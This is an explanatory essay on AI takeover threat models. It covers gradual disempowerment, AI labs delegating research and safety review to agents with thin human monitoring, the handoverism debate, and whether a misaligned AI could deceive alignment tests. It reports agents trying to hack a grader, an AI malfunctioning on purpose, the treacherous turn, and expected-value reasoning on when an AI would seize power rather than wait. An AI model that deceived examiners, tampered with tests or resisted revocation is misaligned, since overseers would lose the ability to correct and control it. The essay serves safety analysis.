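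If AI does the work instead of people, workers no longer receive most of the income, and firms have less reason to make what workers want. Governments have to keep the cooperation of the taxpayers, soldiers and officials they need, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services. If a government is funded by taxes on AI profits and its officials are mostly AI systems, it can ignore its citizens. An ideology that ruined its followers used to run out of people to spread it, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

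These changes reinforce one another. Citizens might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies that profit from replacing workers will have more and more money to spend on influencing the state.

Competition drives the process, as it does in the story of the two trading firms, but Kulveit and colleagues also describe pressures that don't depend on how well the AI makes decisions. Employers of human workers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and follow safety rules, and they face few equivalent costs when they use AI systems. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, so the supply of capable people may shrink before the AI is ready. That would make the change hard to reverse even if everyone later agreed it had been a mistake.

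People could also start handing power to AI before it replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are efficient, but the assistants distort the values expressed in their work, important work could gradually move away from what people want while still being credited to people.

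The people who lose power to AI are often not the ones who gave it away, so not all of this can be accurately described as people giving power away. When an employer chooses to replace her staff with AI, the staff lose the power to strike without being consulted. After enough such choices, even the employer may have less influence over the economy than before, though each decision was in her interest.

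The argument is weakest on explicit control. Voters could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds while they still have the votes, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might stay rich as their relative influence declines. AI companies also have human owners, so power could pass to a small group of people instead of to AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners would struggle to oversee AI labor at that scale. Nobody has seen a modern economy run without human labor, so both the prediction and the objections rest on reasoning from incentives.

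*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes work by Bales that distinguishes domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people, from disenfranchisement, in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mainly about disenfranchisement. Disenfranchisement would benefit a misaligned AI because the institutions that might have resisted the AI would already be much weaker.

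### Handoff inside AI companies

Delegation to AI has gone furthest in the companies that develop it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, defines "Handoff" as the continuing delegation of AI research and development to AI agents inside the company, and divides it into three parts.

| Part of Handoff | What people delegate | Position in late 2026 |
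|---|---|---|
| Work | Writing research code, preparing training data, supplying the reward signal in training | Anthropic's Claude models write more than 90% of the code that the company adds to its codebase |
| Review | Watching agents for harmful behavior and checking the quality of their work | Human safety reviewers see well under 0.01% of agent activity |
| Decisions | Choosing research questions and approving costly or risky steps, such as releasing a model | People still set the overall direction and make the most consequential choices |

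People have handed work to AI very quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of new code at the company rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human labor in August 2026 and 5.7 days by November.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* grades research and development work by how independently AI does it, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% by August. An AI leads when it completes most of a task from a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. The increase partly reflects where the scale separates leading from the level below, at which the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. More than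 90% of the work had reached at least that lower level, so a modest gain in independence could move a lot of it into the higher category. Anthropic found no category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, which is one or two in every thousand, so the total must be between 50 and 100 million. People review about 50 transcripts a week, or at most one in a million of the total. At OpenAI, monitors pass on between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the agents' coding sessions for review.

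These numbers cover only safety review, not the engineers who assign the work and look at the results. Most transcripts are presumably routine, and people would not need to read more of them if the monitors caught every serious problem. But an AI monitor may share blind spots with the agents it watches, and Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well the human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. Human review also has little spare capacity. At 50 flags a week, an incident that produced 5,000 would take almost two years to clear, though a company would surely speed up in an emergency.

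Pistillo and colleagues explain why a company would keep handing work to AI agents using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and agents can do any part of it 100 times faster. Giving the agents the first tenth of the work shortens the project to about 90 days, a speedup of about 11%. Once the agents have nine-tenths of the work, the project takes about 11 days, and the people's share takes 10 of those. Handing over the last tenth cuts the project to one day, making it about 11 times as fast. A company therefore feels the strongest pressure to remove people when they do only a small part of the work. Anthropic has reported that sessions with Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

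The law assumes that the agents can do the last tenth, but at OpenAI they often still need help. In the six months before the company's September report, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

### Decisions, the part that people have kept

Decisions are the part of Handoff that people delegate least. OpenAI reports that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system, and that high-level planning is a tiny fraction of what its agents write. Anthropic finds that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals.

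AI agents are taking on more of the work in some areas of research. In one Anthropic project, agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

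Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the suggestions of the best November 2025 model 51% of the time and those of the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the result shows that Claude improved over time, but not that it has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers.

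Pistillo and colleagues sometimes conflate AI leading a task with AI deciding whether to use the result, which a person can still do. In their summary, they treat the rise to 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. But in their section on decisions, they conclude that people still make the consequential ones.

They report that the companies expect handoff to be complete in 2027 or 2028, meaning that AI agents will develop their successors without any human direction, work, review or approval. One of their two sources is *Automating AI Research*, in which Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) estimated at least a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will exist that could plausibly build its own successor unaided. The other is OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.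 Both sources concern what AI will be able to do, and neither predicts that companies will give AI the authority to do it, which complete handoff also requires.

### How much autonomy other users allow

Most of the evidence about people outside the AI companies concerns programmers, who were the first to use agents heavily. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

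Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which is still a kind of oversight. The stakes were mostly low. Of the individual actions agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

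By August, Anthropic had made automatic approval the standard setting in Claude Code on most of its plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and that a quarter of sessions had started in a mode that skips the requests. An AI classifier now checks each action, blocks those that look dangerous and lets the rest go ahead.

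Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers, gave them coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, but the gap between them and the classifier is very large.

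Here, users who gave up checking seem to have gained both speed and safety, whereas in the story of the two trading firms, a firm has to choose between them. Teams using automatic approval completed about 25% more code changes, though more productive teams may also have been quicker to adopt it. Automatic approval is safer against ordinary mistakes, but it would be safer against a misaligned AI only if the classifier did not share the agent's blind spots. The checking also now depends on one developer instead of many thousands of users.

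People keep more control over plans than over single actions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take a particular action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, found a similar pattern. Of those surveyed, 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 51% in documentation, but only 34% did so in planning and 39% in security.

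In the same survey, autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of work. This suggests that competition has not yet forced everyone to stop checking, since developers doing the same work should then look more alike. But competition could still lead people to hand over power if less careful developers do better and others copy them or lose their jobs to them. A survey of current habits cannot show whether that is happening.

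### Whether delegated tasks add up to power

All these figures count tasks, and a person can delegate many tasks without losing any power. The partners in a law firm may leave every letter and search to their staff, but they still choose the clients and can dismiss anyone who works badly. Claude's 90% share of Anthropic's new code could reflect the same kind of delegation, in which case it would be little evidence of who controls the company.

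Sienicki and Sienicki call delegation a catastrophe only if people have lost their influence over the direction of civilization and have permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets that standard, and nothing that AI companies or their customers have done so far comes close. Individual users often need only a few clicks to take back what they have given. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that most let users edit or cancel permissions they had already granted.

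The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can treat an agent's autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable it is. Anthropic altered how most of its customers supervise their agents by changing a default setting in Claude Code. It could make the setting stricter just as easily, though it might lose business to less strict competitors.

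Delegated tasks can still turn into power in two ways. First, whoever prepares a decision may come to make it. Suppose a company's AI offers the board three sites for a new data center, with estimates that nobody else in the company could produce. The board chooses freely among the three, but the AI has already ruled out every other site and the option of not building. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were secretly assigned to favor one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. The size of the effect depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway.

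*Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that a person in a long chain of delegation may keep only nominal authority, and may be there mainly to take the blame. It recommends deliberate friction, such as making people justify an approval when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. The faster of the two trading firms removed this sort of delay.

The other way is through many small delegations, each of them reversible, that can add up to one that isn't. If ten shipping firms each use AI to cut their costs by 30%, any one of them can switch its AI off at any time, but it would lose its customers to the other nine. If all ten switched off together, they would lose only the 30% savings, but no firm can make the others do so. A government could, if it had the authority and was willing to accept the higher costs. Whether delegation adds up to a loss of power therefore depends a great deal on whether any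 institution can reverse it for everyone at once. The pessimism in MIRI's essay comes mainly from the view that none can.

Even then, people who could no longer do without AI might still be able to choose which AI they use and what they use it for. The decisions that matter most to a misaligned AI are those about its own retraining, deployment and replacement. People at the leading companies still make these decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues could not establish which of them the companies have committed to leaving to people. Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions as AI takes over more of its research, but has not yet said which decisions.

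## Whether people would give up final control

A company that lets an AI write its code can later reverse that decision. A misaligned AI would never need to seize power only if people also gave up the ability to reverse such decisions and to retrain or replace the AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing this control without ever choosing to. In the autumn of 2026, a public dispute began under the name of "handoverism" over whether people should choose to give it up.

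### People who would choose it

Much of the dispute concerns *Against Against Handover*, an October essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. According to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh, in *AI* (2026), Alexander separates two views that critics tend to lump together. Successionists want AI to replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even if that means overriding human interests, and almost everyone in AI safety opposes them. Handoverists put human interests first, but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds this view plausible.

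He distinguishes five forms of AI rule, which he calls Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. "Kemalist" alludes to Turkey, where the army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic and removed governments that it thought had strayed. "Night Watchman" comes from political philosophy, where a night-watchman state protects people from violence and theft and otherwise leaves them alone.

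If the forms of AI rule work as their names suggest, they differ mainly in how much of life the AI runs. This is separate from whether people can dismiss the AI. A President Claude that had to stand for reelection and left office when it lost would hold only delegated power, while an AI night watchman that nobody could dismiss would have final control, even if it rarely used it.

In the fifth form, people clearly give up final control. If they built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". He suggests prompting it to arrange the world as it sees fit. The scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo, in *Handing over humanity* (2026), thinks he favors this form, though she is not certain she has understood him correctly.

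Teslo found few concrete accounts of what handover would involve. She considers *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that some of the most prominent people in AI safety published in July 2026, the most concrete. It troubles her that this proposal belongs among the hopeful visions of the future. In those visions, humanity survives in comfort but no longer decides where its civilization is going. She cannot see what democracy would mean in such a future or when most people would have consented to it.

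A few people want something closer to succession. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis has proposed that creating our successors might fulfill humanity's purpose. Teslo has overheard people say it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took our place. She doesn't think many people hold this view, but an AI with alien goals would face less resistance from those who do than from Alexander, since its goals would only have to seem better to them than ours.

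### People who expect it

One of the people who told Teslo about handover builds AI at a large company. He called handover "not my preferred outcome", but he thinks nobody can now stop superintelligence, and he sees no other option once it exists. He is more afraid that everyone might die.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes this attitude is widespread in the industry. His essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), adapted from a lecture at Harvard, attacks the expectation that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The essay gives his own views, not OpenAI's. In the lecture, he said people in the industry agree on this because they share an intuition that it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He told his audience he despised the consensus, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI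 Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

As evidence against inevitability, Dean Ball argues that if its believers had heard a description of today's AI five or ten years ago, they would have expected far more unemployment than there is. This is a fair point about their record, but employment is a weak guide to final control. A country could keep or lose the ability to switch off its AI systems whether or not most of its people have jobs. Ball also concedes that he may be wrong. If autonomous AI companies begin to beat human ones, he thinks many of the basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

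It is hard to say how many people in AI safety accept handover. By Parekh's account, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the labs. Her figure is a guess based on people who were willing to talk to her, and she had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay. "Some version" also includes both people who would welcome an AI ruler and people who dread one. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Connor Williams, 2026) repeats the figure as the share that "supports" handover. The lab worker in Teslo's essay would presumably count toward her estimate, though it would be odd to call him a supporter.

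People who are resigned to handing over control may be nearly as useful to a misaligned AI as people who welcome it, because neither group is likely to resist much. But resigned people could change their minds more easily. Someone who accepts handover only because they think nobody can stop superintelligence would have no reason to accept it if governments showed that they could stop it.

### The dispute over Anthropic

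On November 25, Madison Mills of Axios reported that top AI executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, which her sources described as the belief that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Critics told her that this was a slippery slope toward giving up free will. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that "top AI executives" mostly means OpenAI, a competitor. He also objects to the charge itself, since everyone who uses an AI agent gives it some decision-making power, as he does when he uses Claude Code.

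He has a point, because the word "some" covers everything from a coding assistant to an all-powerful AI. The people who spoke to Axios accused Anthropic of wanting handover, but what they described could equally be delegation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. He said that his essays constantly stress the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Mowshowitz checked and found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a 2023 Anthropic slide, which came to light in a lawsuit and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". He doubts that the slide had full corporate approval. The phrase also doesn't clearly describe a handover, since an AI kept in a box would presumably still be under someone's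 control.

Williams is not persuaded. He thinks that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. One of them may be Tom Brown, a co-founder. Parekh lists him as expecting a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. (In this dispute, people often use "handoff" to mean handover, not the delegation of research that Apollo Research calls Handoff.) Parekh classes Amodei as ambiguous. Amodei once named the Culture, the civilization run by benevolent AI "Minds" in Iain M. Banks's novels, as the closest picture of a good future.

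The journalist Garrison Lovely objects in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that Amodei treats democratic involvement in AI as nice to have, some years from now. In September, a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. Amodei said he would, to the right combination of governments, then softened this to oversight or "some kind of joint governance", which would be "the work of years". Yet he has written that AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027.

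That gap seems more important than the argument over what Amodei privately wants. Even if he is entirely sincere, AI may become powerful before the institutions that are supposed to govern it exist. Until then, a company would make the final decisions, and it already delegates most of its coding and almost all of its safety review to AI.

### Whether the objectors have an alternative

Researchers as well as executives have objected. The alignment researcher Jan Leike disavowed the silent consensus. The computer scientist Boaz Barak also wants people to keep control, and he has sketched how they might do it. In Mowshowitz's summary of the plan, people would use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use their lead to keep them from becoming capable enough to endanger the world.

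A lead for the aligned AIs is not enough by itself. If misaligned AIs trail by a year and nothing else holds them back, they reach the dangerous level a year later. The plan would therefore need a limit on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. The plan would also need someone to tell the aligned AIs from the misaligned ones. Barak agrees that on the current path people will quickly lose control.

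Mowshowitz praises Barak's post but thinks it shows that the objectors have no plan. As far as he can tell, every proposed alternative to handover either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. The only exception he knows of is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks most AI companies know that handover is unwanted, have nothing better to offer, and talk vaguely about democracy, hoping that someone will work out a solution later with help from the new AIs.

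An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" gave one reason for the instability. He wrote that it is easy to oppose handing over control in principle, but that betting on the machine future has been the best predictor of success for decades. Whatever their original goals, he added, organizations end up "giving more of oneself to it". This is the same pattern as in the example of the two trading firms, except that here the careless firm gives up final authority.

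Even if Mowshowitz is right that human control is unstable, a misaligned AI might still need to seize power. Human control could end because an AI seizes it rather than because people give it away. It may also last for years, and a misaligned AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may not be able to wait that long.

### What the public wants

If asked, Americans would very probably refuse to give up final control. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans wanted AI kept under human control, and 64% said it was moving too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Justin Hendrix's *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down.

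Part of that spread comes from the polls' different wording. Max Roser, in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI. Many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one. In a Pew survey, 37% did, while 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. But all five surveys found more people negative than positive.

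People who dislike AI might still accept being governed by it. Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026) reports a survey that is more relevant to that question. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans about the futures that people in Silicon Valley describe as utopias, and found that respondents did not consider those futures desirable. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the result probably depends more on how the pollsters described the futures than on who happened to answer.

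These polls are strong evidence against a handover that a society openly debates and agrees to. They are weaker evidence about other routes, and nobody has proposed a referendum. Lovely points out that when Anthropic consulted around 1,000 Americans, it asked what values Claude should have, but not whether to build it, and remained free to decide what to do with the answers.

People can also act against their own opinions. Someone may sincerely want humans to keep control of AI and still approve nearly everything an agent asks to do, as Claude Code's users did. On the inevitability view that Dean Ball describes, handover could happen without public approval as long as opponents never got a clear occasion to refuse.

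### Why governments would want the last word

Governments are a more serious obstacle than public opinion, because their leaders would be giving up their own power and can use force to keep it. A president who gave an AI irrevocable command of the army could not stop it from breaking its promises. Senior officers would be in the same position, and they would also lose the ability to refuse or correct orders. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They agreed on little else about AI, but neither had anything to gain from a machine that could start a war without his approval.

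President Trump has given no sign of wanting to hand over any control. When he rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix relates, and a leader who sees AI as the source of victory will want to own it. Trump has also taken to calling AI "superior intelligence". Steven Cash, in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (2026), a hostile commentary, reads the phrase as part of a claim to be the technology's indispensable guardian, though it might sound like deference.

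A state might also step in before a company could hand over any control. Amodei has written that a competent official, reporting to a head of state on the AI "country of geniuses" he describes, would probably call it "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". A government that believed such a report would be very unlikely to leave the decision to the company, let alone its AI.

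However, the same rivalry gradually weakens people's final control. A commander who reviews every target may lose to one who lets the AI choose, so each side has reason to give its systems more freedom while insisting that a person remains in charge. The military leaders in Christiano's scenario, whose order nobody carries out, had never agreed to hand over control either. Governments would also find it easiest to trust an AI they regarded as their own. They would check it carefully for a foreign power's influence, but perhaps less carefully for goals that belong to no country.

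A government seems unlikely to hand over control explicitly while its leaders believe they can still win or hold their ground without doing so. A handover becomes more plausible if they expect to lose otherwise, or if they come to trust an AI more than they trust each other. Alexander's condition is meant for the second case.

### Whether a misaligned AI could pass the test

Alexander would hand over control only to an AI that people had determined, to their own satisfaction, to be fully aligned. Teslo wonders how anyone could ever determine that. Alexander's condition allows for a mistake, because a misaligned AI would meet it if it convinced people that it was fully aligned.

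A misaligned AI might pass the examination by deceit. If it is capable and knows what its examiners hope to see, it can behave that way until the handover is complete. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn with an examination added, and the prospect of a handover would strengthen the AI's reasons to wait. The AI might also pass honestly, if the examiners never test it in a situation where its goals and ours would lead to different actions. The game-playing agent from the coin experiment wasn't hiding anything, yet it would have passed every test in which the coin was in its usual place.

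Of these two AIs, the one that deceives its examiners has seized power, even if people transfer it in a public ceremony, while the other has been given it. The company AI that nobody ever asked about its goals could gain a great deal by keeping quiet, but an alignment test removes that option because examiners ask about those goals. Among misaligned AIs, only those that pass the test in good faith would be given final control.

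The examiners need to find out, while people can still overrule the AI, how it will behave once nobody can. They could try to fool it into thinking that it already had control, but this gets harder as the AI gets better at noticing such tricks, and Alexander's "God" would be better at noticing them than anyone. Or they could look for its goals inside the network, but the result would depend on how well they could interpret what they found.

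AI systems already sometimes try to cheat. Brittney Ball writes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the grader that was scoring their performance. This attempt was discovered, so it is weak evidence about whether a more capable AI would get away with one. It does suggest that examiners should expect some AIs to tamper with a test instead of taking it.

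How confident examiners can be in an AI that passes depends on what share of misaligned AIs would pass and how common misaligned AIs are. Suppose half of all candidates are misaligned and every aligned candidate passes. If one in ten of the misaligned candidates also passes, about 9% of the AIs that pass are misaligned. If half of them pass, the figure is 33%. If all of them pass, it is 50%, the same as before the test, so passing is no evidence of alignment. Developers who retrain each failed candidate until it passes may raise the figure without noticing, because some of that training will teach the AI to pass the test without changing its goals.

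People who disagree about alignment would also interpret the same passed test differently. Researchers at MIRI think a superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that building one with anything like current methods would probably end in human extinction (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, *The Problem*, 2025). If 95% of candidates were misaligned and a test caught nine in ten of them, about two-thirds of the AIs that passed would still be misaligned. Others are more hopeful, including Carlsmith, whose *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) describes how researchers could solve the technical part of the problem. That would leave fewer misaligned candidates to catch, so someone who shares his view could reasonably trust a passed test that MIRI's researchers would not.

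Developers currently do most of the examining of their own AIs, and they have a commercial interest in the result. Amodei conceded in September that although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An examiner who wanted to sell the AI, or who feared that a rival was about to hand control to a worse one, would be easier to satisfy.

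A stricter test would keep more misaligned AIs from being given control, but it would also change what those AIs do. The AI in the earlier illustration has a 50% chance of seizing power after two years and a 95% chance after five. Suppose it would lose everything if it failed the test, as it would if an attack failed. It would then prefer the test to an attack only if it thought its chance of passing was above 50% after two years, or above 95% after five. Such an AI can wait for people to give it control if the test is easy to fool, but a good test makes seizing power the better option and gives the AI a reason to act before anyone examines it.

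## What delegated power leaves out

An AI that people trusted and kept giving more power could still have reason to seize control, because any grant people are likely to make leaves out some of what the AI would have if nobody could overrule it. It would not need to want power for its own sake. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) sees no reason to expect machines to share human motives such as a lust for power, but notes that more resources help with nearly any goal.

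Suppose the company's board has given control of purchasing, hiring and the building program to its AI, which wants as much hardware as possible running copies of itself. The board can still take these powers back, and it expects the AI to use them for the company's business. The board cannot stop other companies from building AIs with other goals. It has also given the powers to whichever model holds the job, so next year's model will inherit them.

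How much these gaps matter depends on how likely a takeover is to succeed. If control is worth 1 to the AI, failure is worth 0 and it has no inhibitions about attacking, it will attack only when the fraction of that value it loses to the gaps is greater than its chance of failure. An AI with a 99% chance of success would attack if the gaps deprived it of 2% of the value of control. With a 60% chance, it would accept losing up to 40%.

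### The four gaps

People can revoke power they have delegated. Bensinger and colleagues argue that an AI capably pursuing a goal would treat this as a problem even without an instinct for self-preservation, since almost any goal is more likely to be reached if the AI is still running. Retraining is an obstacle for the same reason.

Even a small risk of revocation adds up. If people have a 2% chance of revoking an AI's power each year, the AI has a 90% chance of keeping it for five years but only a 13% chance of keeping it for a century. For a 90% chance of keeping it for a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.01%. Revocable power is nearly as good as permanent power for an AI whose goals concern the next five years, but much worse for one whose goals concern the distant future.

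People also grant power for particular purposes. The board pays for servers because they earn money, and it will stop when another server would cost more than it brings in. The AI would keep adding servers past that point. It could run a few extra copies of itself and record them as tests, but hiding this from the board would already be a small seizure of power.

The conflict is more serious at the scale of a society. Bensinger and colleagues point out that the air, sunlight, water and food people depend on consist of matter and energy that an AI could put to other uses. They think a superintelligence that built machinery at an exponential rate could make the Earth uninhabitable within months through waste products and heat, even if it did not regard people as a threat. No electorate would approve that, but this is the extreme case because it assumes a goal that always benefits from more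 resources. An AI with a limited goal, such as putting seventeen tungsten cubes on the moon, would have little use for the resources people need, except perhaps to prevent interference with the cubes.

Delegated power also doesn't protect an AI from rivals. As Bensinger and colleagues note, people could threaten a superintelligence by building a second one with different goals. If a company or country gave an AI permanent authority over its own affairs, that decision would not bind anyone else. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance per year of building an AI strong enough to displace the first, the chance that at least one would succeed within a year would be about 40%.

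Rivals could also give an AI with local ambitions a reason to seek power worldwide. The company's AI might be content with controlling its own company if nobody outside could take that control away. But to be safe from every possible rival, it would need some control over every laboratory and chip factory that could produce one.

People might give an AI this kind of control. Barak's plan, for example, depends on aligned AIs to police the others. If people mistakenly gave that job to a misaligned AI, it could suppress its rivals with official approval.

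People also usually give power to a role rather than to whoever holds it. A departing employee keeps the salary she has earned, but an AI that loses its job keeps nothing, and its successor gets the passwords, the budget and the staff. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026, other models received most of the computing power that Astra-class models lost.

The loss is especially large for the company's AI, because it wants the hardware to run copies of itself. If a new model fills the servers with its own copies, the old model's goal is served no better than if the servers were empty. An AI that wanted more hardware, whatever ran on it, might lose little by being replaced. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered a similar case, in which an AI expects its developers to give the next system much the same goal. Such an AI may be indifferent to its own shutdown, and may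 even malfunction on purpose if that would lead the developers to a wrong conclusion.

### The treacherous turn

These gaps could give a misaligned AI a motive for seizing control long before it was able to. It would then have reason to cooperate while it was weak, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. As it became more intelligent, it would cooperate more convincingly, because it would better understand what people want to see.

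Bostrom imagined a scenario in which early automated systems cause accidents and more intelligent ones cause fewer. After years of this, people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI, and dismiss anyone who disagrees as a doomsayer who has been wrong before. They are right about systems too weak to gain anything by turning against people. But all their evidence comes from such systems, so they cannot tell from it when the pattern is about to reverse.

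In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares detecting a misaligned AI to seeing a coup coming, since plotters choose whatever behavior will hide the plot. He expects some warning signs, but thinks they could easily be ambiguous and arrive while companies are under great pressure to keep building. His argument assumes, as a starting point for analysis, that developers take no specific countermeasures. Bensinger and colleagues compare safety testing to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game. A player who knows that the power isn't real and that you are watching reveals very little.

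The AI may start plotting only after people have given it power. Suppose the company's AI does honest work for four years because it has never come across a takeover plan worth considering. In the fifth year, the board puts it in charge of security, and it notices that it could now lock everyone out for good. An investigator who had read all its earlier reasoning would have found no plan, because there was none. The investigator needed to know how the AI would behave once it had a better option.

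### Decisive strategic advantage

A treacherous turn succeeds only if the AI has a decisive strategic advantage when it acts. Bostrom considered whether anyone with such an advantage would use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not try to conquer the world.

Bostrom gave several reasons why people might hold back where an AI would not. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because a second fortune is worth less to them than the first. Few governments would risk their whole territory for a small chance at a much larger one. People also have rules they will not break for gain, and a government has to persuade its officials and soldiers to go along with its plans. An AI might value every additional resource equally, have no such rules and face no dissent among its copies.

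An AI might resemble people more than Bostrom expected, since developers now train AIs on human writing. Whether an AI's copies would cooperate is also an open question. Bostrom's comparison shows that human restraint is poor evidence about AIs in general, but we can't predict from it how a particular AI would use its lead.

How much power people give the AI makes little difference to whether it can win, because a decisive strategic advantage comes from the AI's own ability. But it may affect how soon the AI can act and how well it can hide. Bensinger and colleagues expect a hostile superintelligence to make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it can strike decisively, and people could help it become indispensable by giving it more work.

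### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, make the best-known recent argument that a misaligned AI would seize power. They argue that any superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone on Earth.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers reward behavior in training but do not choose the preferences that produce it. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who like ice cream. They expect a mature AI's preferences to be complicated, almost impossible to predict and very unlikely to match ours. In their view, such an AI could get more of what it wanted by using the world's resources itself, and people would be an obstacle.

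They next argue that a superintelligence would hardly need human permission, because it would be much better than people at science and engineering and could design and build whatever it needed. Bensinger and colleagues, who include Yudkowsky and Soares, suggest imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. In a week, they would do about 200 years of thinking. Once such an AI had its own factories and power supply, people could take back everything they had given it without depriving it of anything it needed.

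Developers would also have no second chance. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by Matthew Barnett and others at the company Mechanize, quotes the book's description of the central difficulty as "navigating the gap between before and after". "Before" is when the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and "after" is when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker AI, but the ideas have to work on the stronger one the first time.

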